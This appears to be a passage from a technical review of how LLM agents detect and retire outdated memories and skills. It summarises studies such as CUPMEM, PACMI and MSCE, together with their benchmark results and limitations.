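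Agents did not always use the right value when it was in the prompt. On the tasks with changed facts, retrieval supplied the latest value in 55 final sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The true share of unused values may be lower than 45%, because the tracing program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. Outdated memories were not the only cause, since agents given full transcripts also failed to use up to half of the facts supplied in tasks that required several facts at once, none of which had changed.

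Mishra and Mishra also measured the harm from stale records directly. They added such records to the memory at a known rate and defined the harm as

success rate with a clean memory − success rate with a corrupted memory.

In customer support, with a corruption rate of 30%, the agent with both a list of facts and retrieval lost 25 percentage points. This was the only loss that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent with only the list lost 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, but at most five when fixed text patterns extracted them. The patterns rejected many of the corrupted records, but someone had to write them by hand for each kind of work.

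### When a stored procedure no longer fits

Developers usually test a skill before they add it to a library, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a review of agents that write programs for robots and other machines. The test shows only that the skill worked when it was stored. Jiang and colleagues therefore end their account of a skill's life with a stage in which the system monitors how the skill performs and revises, replaces or retires it.

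A skill can be poor from the start rather than outdated. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills selected by people raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Some of the self-written skills were already wrong or too specific when they were written, so watching for change would not have helped.

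Some outdated skills fail visibly, for example when a website removes the button that a script clicks, but others keep running. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned to buy the cheapest basket by finding the cheapest acceptable item in each category and adding up the prices. If the shop then introduces a discount for buying certain items together, the procedure still runs without an error and the sum is still correct, but the basket may no longer be the cheapest.

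The parts of a procedure can also go out of date at different rates. Cao reviewed the development of a shopping script across six versions of a test website. The code needed changes for the third, fourth and fifth versions because prices, buttons and page boundaries had moved. The separate written procedure (search each category, reject false matches, add the lowest prices) apparently needed no changes. This suggests storing the general steps separately from the code that operates a particular page, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one task, a person helped adapt the code, and nobody kept verified copies of each version.

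Cao then tested whether a mismatched procedure misleads a model. The model received a shopping problem with one of three stored procedures or with none. Each problem broke an assumption of the original procedure by asking for several units of each item, presenting the products in a table, or including a discount. In one discount problem, the two individually cheapest items cost $8 together, but another pair cost $7 after the discount. For each mismatch, Cao defined in advance the error that an outdated procedure would produce, such as choosing the $8 pair. None of the 32 answers contained these errors.

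That result supports only a narrow conclusion. Cao tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and ran each combination of problem and procedure once. Only nine answers involved both a stored procedure and a discount the model could have missed. Even if those nine were independent trials, a true error rate of 28% would produce no errors about one time in twenty. An earlier pilot also contained a possible counterexample. On one problem, the model chose the correct $20 basket without a stored procedure but a $36.80 basket with either of two stored procedures. Follow-up tests did not find the cause.

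The prompts also contained all the information needed to solve each problem, so the model may have ignored the procedure. Ignoring stored material protects an agent from outdated information but hurts it when the material is correct, as in the 25 sessions where Mishra and Mishra's agents did not act on the correct value. A stronger test would put the discount on a page that the agent visits only if it checks whether its routine still applies.

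### Revising memories as new ones arrive

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built, decides which old memories have lapsed when a new message arrives, before anybody asks a question. It files each memory under a fixed scheme of ten areas of life, such as health or transport, each with several slots. After each conversation it proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts statements about the user's present situation and assigns each to a slot.
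2. It compares each statement with existing entries in the same slot, and adds, refines or replaces entries as needed.
3. It lists older memories elsewhere that the news might affect. A language model predicts which areas to search, and a limited search of the whole store serves as a backup.
4. A language model decides whether each listed memory should stay active, become stale or be replaced. If the old value is unsafe but the new one is unclear, CUPMEM marks the current value as unknown.
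5. When a question arrives, CUPMEM checks what it assumes, rejects outdated assumptions and bases the answer on active memories.

CUPMEM files the new statement about the broken leg under health. It then extends the search to transport, where it marks the cycling commute as stale. The user hasn't mentioned another way of getting to work, so CUPMEM records the current means of commuting as unknown. The old entry stays in the archive and could return when the leg heals.

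CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on false premises and nearly as large on direct questions. On everyday requests it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro. Marking a memory as stale is evidently not enough to produce good advice, at least with a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

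The benchmark cannot measure how many valid memories CUPMEM retires by mistake, because every scenario contains an outdated memory and all three questions are about that memory. A system that called every old memory doubtful would pass all the outright questions, just as a drift detector that constantly raises alarms detects every change. A fair test of CUPMEM would require histories in which the new message sounds relevant but leaves the old memories valid, such as a user mentioning that their brother has broken a leg.

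In CUPMEM, a memory's past success probably does not delay its retirement much. The system attaches a confidence score to the new statement, but no step counts how often the old one proved right, so a habit mentioned a hundred times goes through the same decision as one mentioned once. The model that makes the decision might still be less likely to retire a memory if it sees a long list of supporting evidence, but Chao and colleagues did not test that. Without a count, one misread remark can also retire a memory that many conversations supported.

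### Tracking what depends on a memory

When a memory lapses, conclusions drawn from it may lapse too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, record these links explicitly, an idea they trace to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which withdrew a conclusion when its justification failed. Suppose that an agent has stored "The user cycles to work". This supports the claim "The user needs no parking space", which the agent used in a decision to decline a parking permit. After the injury, PACMI would work through the chain:

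1. A language model classifies how the new message relates to each candidate memory, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
2. PACMI marks the directly replaced memory, here the cycling commute, as superseded.
3. It follows the recorded links. The claim about parking becomes "needs verification", and the decision about the permit becomes "historical only".
4. When it searches for current information, it ranks active memories higher and superseded ones lower. For questions about the past, it favours the old records.
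5. If a question assumes a superseded fact, PACMI adds the old and the current fact to the prompt so that the model can correct the assumption.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with 300 questions. PACMI made three errors, and the best alternative, a system modelled on A-mem, made 29. The whole difference came from questions with a false premise. A simplified version of CUPMEM answered 80% correctly, but it lacked the search for indirectly affected memories, so its score is weak evidence about the full system. The test also showed the danger of overwriting old memories, since a system that did this answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

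Most of PACMI's advantage came from checking the premise of each question. Without that check, errors on the 100 false-premise questions rose from three to 50. When PACMI did not follow the links, errors over all 300 questions rose from three to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the model usually saw the new fact even without the links. The links might matter more in a larger store.

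The larger gap in the evidence is that people supplied the links between memories. An agent in use would have to infer them itself, for example that a decision about parking rested on a habit of cycling, and most systems failed at this step in STALE. The test included memories that should stay active, and PACMI retired none of them. But every memory linked to the replaced one was supposed to change, so the test could not show whether PACMI would wrongly change linked memories that should stay the same.

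In PACMI, a long record of success does not protect a memory from warnings, and extra support can make it more vulnerable to them. If several links reach one memory, the strongest warning applies. Suppose a claim rests on ten independent memories, each with a 5% chance of being superseded within a year. The chance that at least one is superseded, which would mark the claim for verification, is about 40%, compared with 5% for a claim that rests on one such memory. Yet the claim with ten supports is probably safer, because if one is superseded, the other nine usually remain. Wang and colleagues did not test this rule, since each of their cases contains a single chain.

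### Reliability scores that retire skills

For skills, an agent can often observe whether each use succeeded. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, use these outcomes in a system called MSCE. It records the steps of past tasks, looks for procedures that recur across tasks, and turns a procedure into a skill only if the evidence suggests that it helps and recent cases still fit it. It then gives each skill a reliability score:

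η = (successful uses + 1) / (all uses + 2).

Skills with high scores appear in the agent's searches. Skills with low scores stay on probation or go into an archive.

The learner that assumes a fixed world uses this same formula, so each past success delays a skill's retirement. If the system archived skills that score below 50%, one that had worked 100 times would have to fail 101 times in a row, while a skill with only two earlier successes would be archived after three failures. The most trusted skills would therefore stay in use longest after they stopped working. Applying a forgetting factor of 0.9 to the counts would reduce the 101 failures to seven.

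If a user corrects or rejects a result, MSCE may narrow the range of situations in which the skill applies. After a burst of tool failures, it adds a warning to the agent's next prompt. These faster responses may prevent many repeated errors before the score falls far.

On a benchmark covering five kinds of work, MSCE had the highest success rate in four and tied for the highest in the fifth. In software engineering, it completed 54% of tasks, compared with 38% for the same agent without stored experience. These figures show that the skills were useful, but they don't measure how quickly MSCE retires a skill after its environment changes.

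A success rate also counts every failure equally. A failure caused by a network fault provides almost no information about the skill, but an error message about a function that no longer exists can show at once that every later call will fail, however often the skill worked before. An agent that reads the message could suspend the skill after that single failure and test it again when the software next changes. The retest is needed because a suspended skill collects no new results, so its score cannot recover by itself if the old interface returns.
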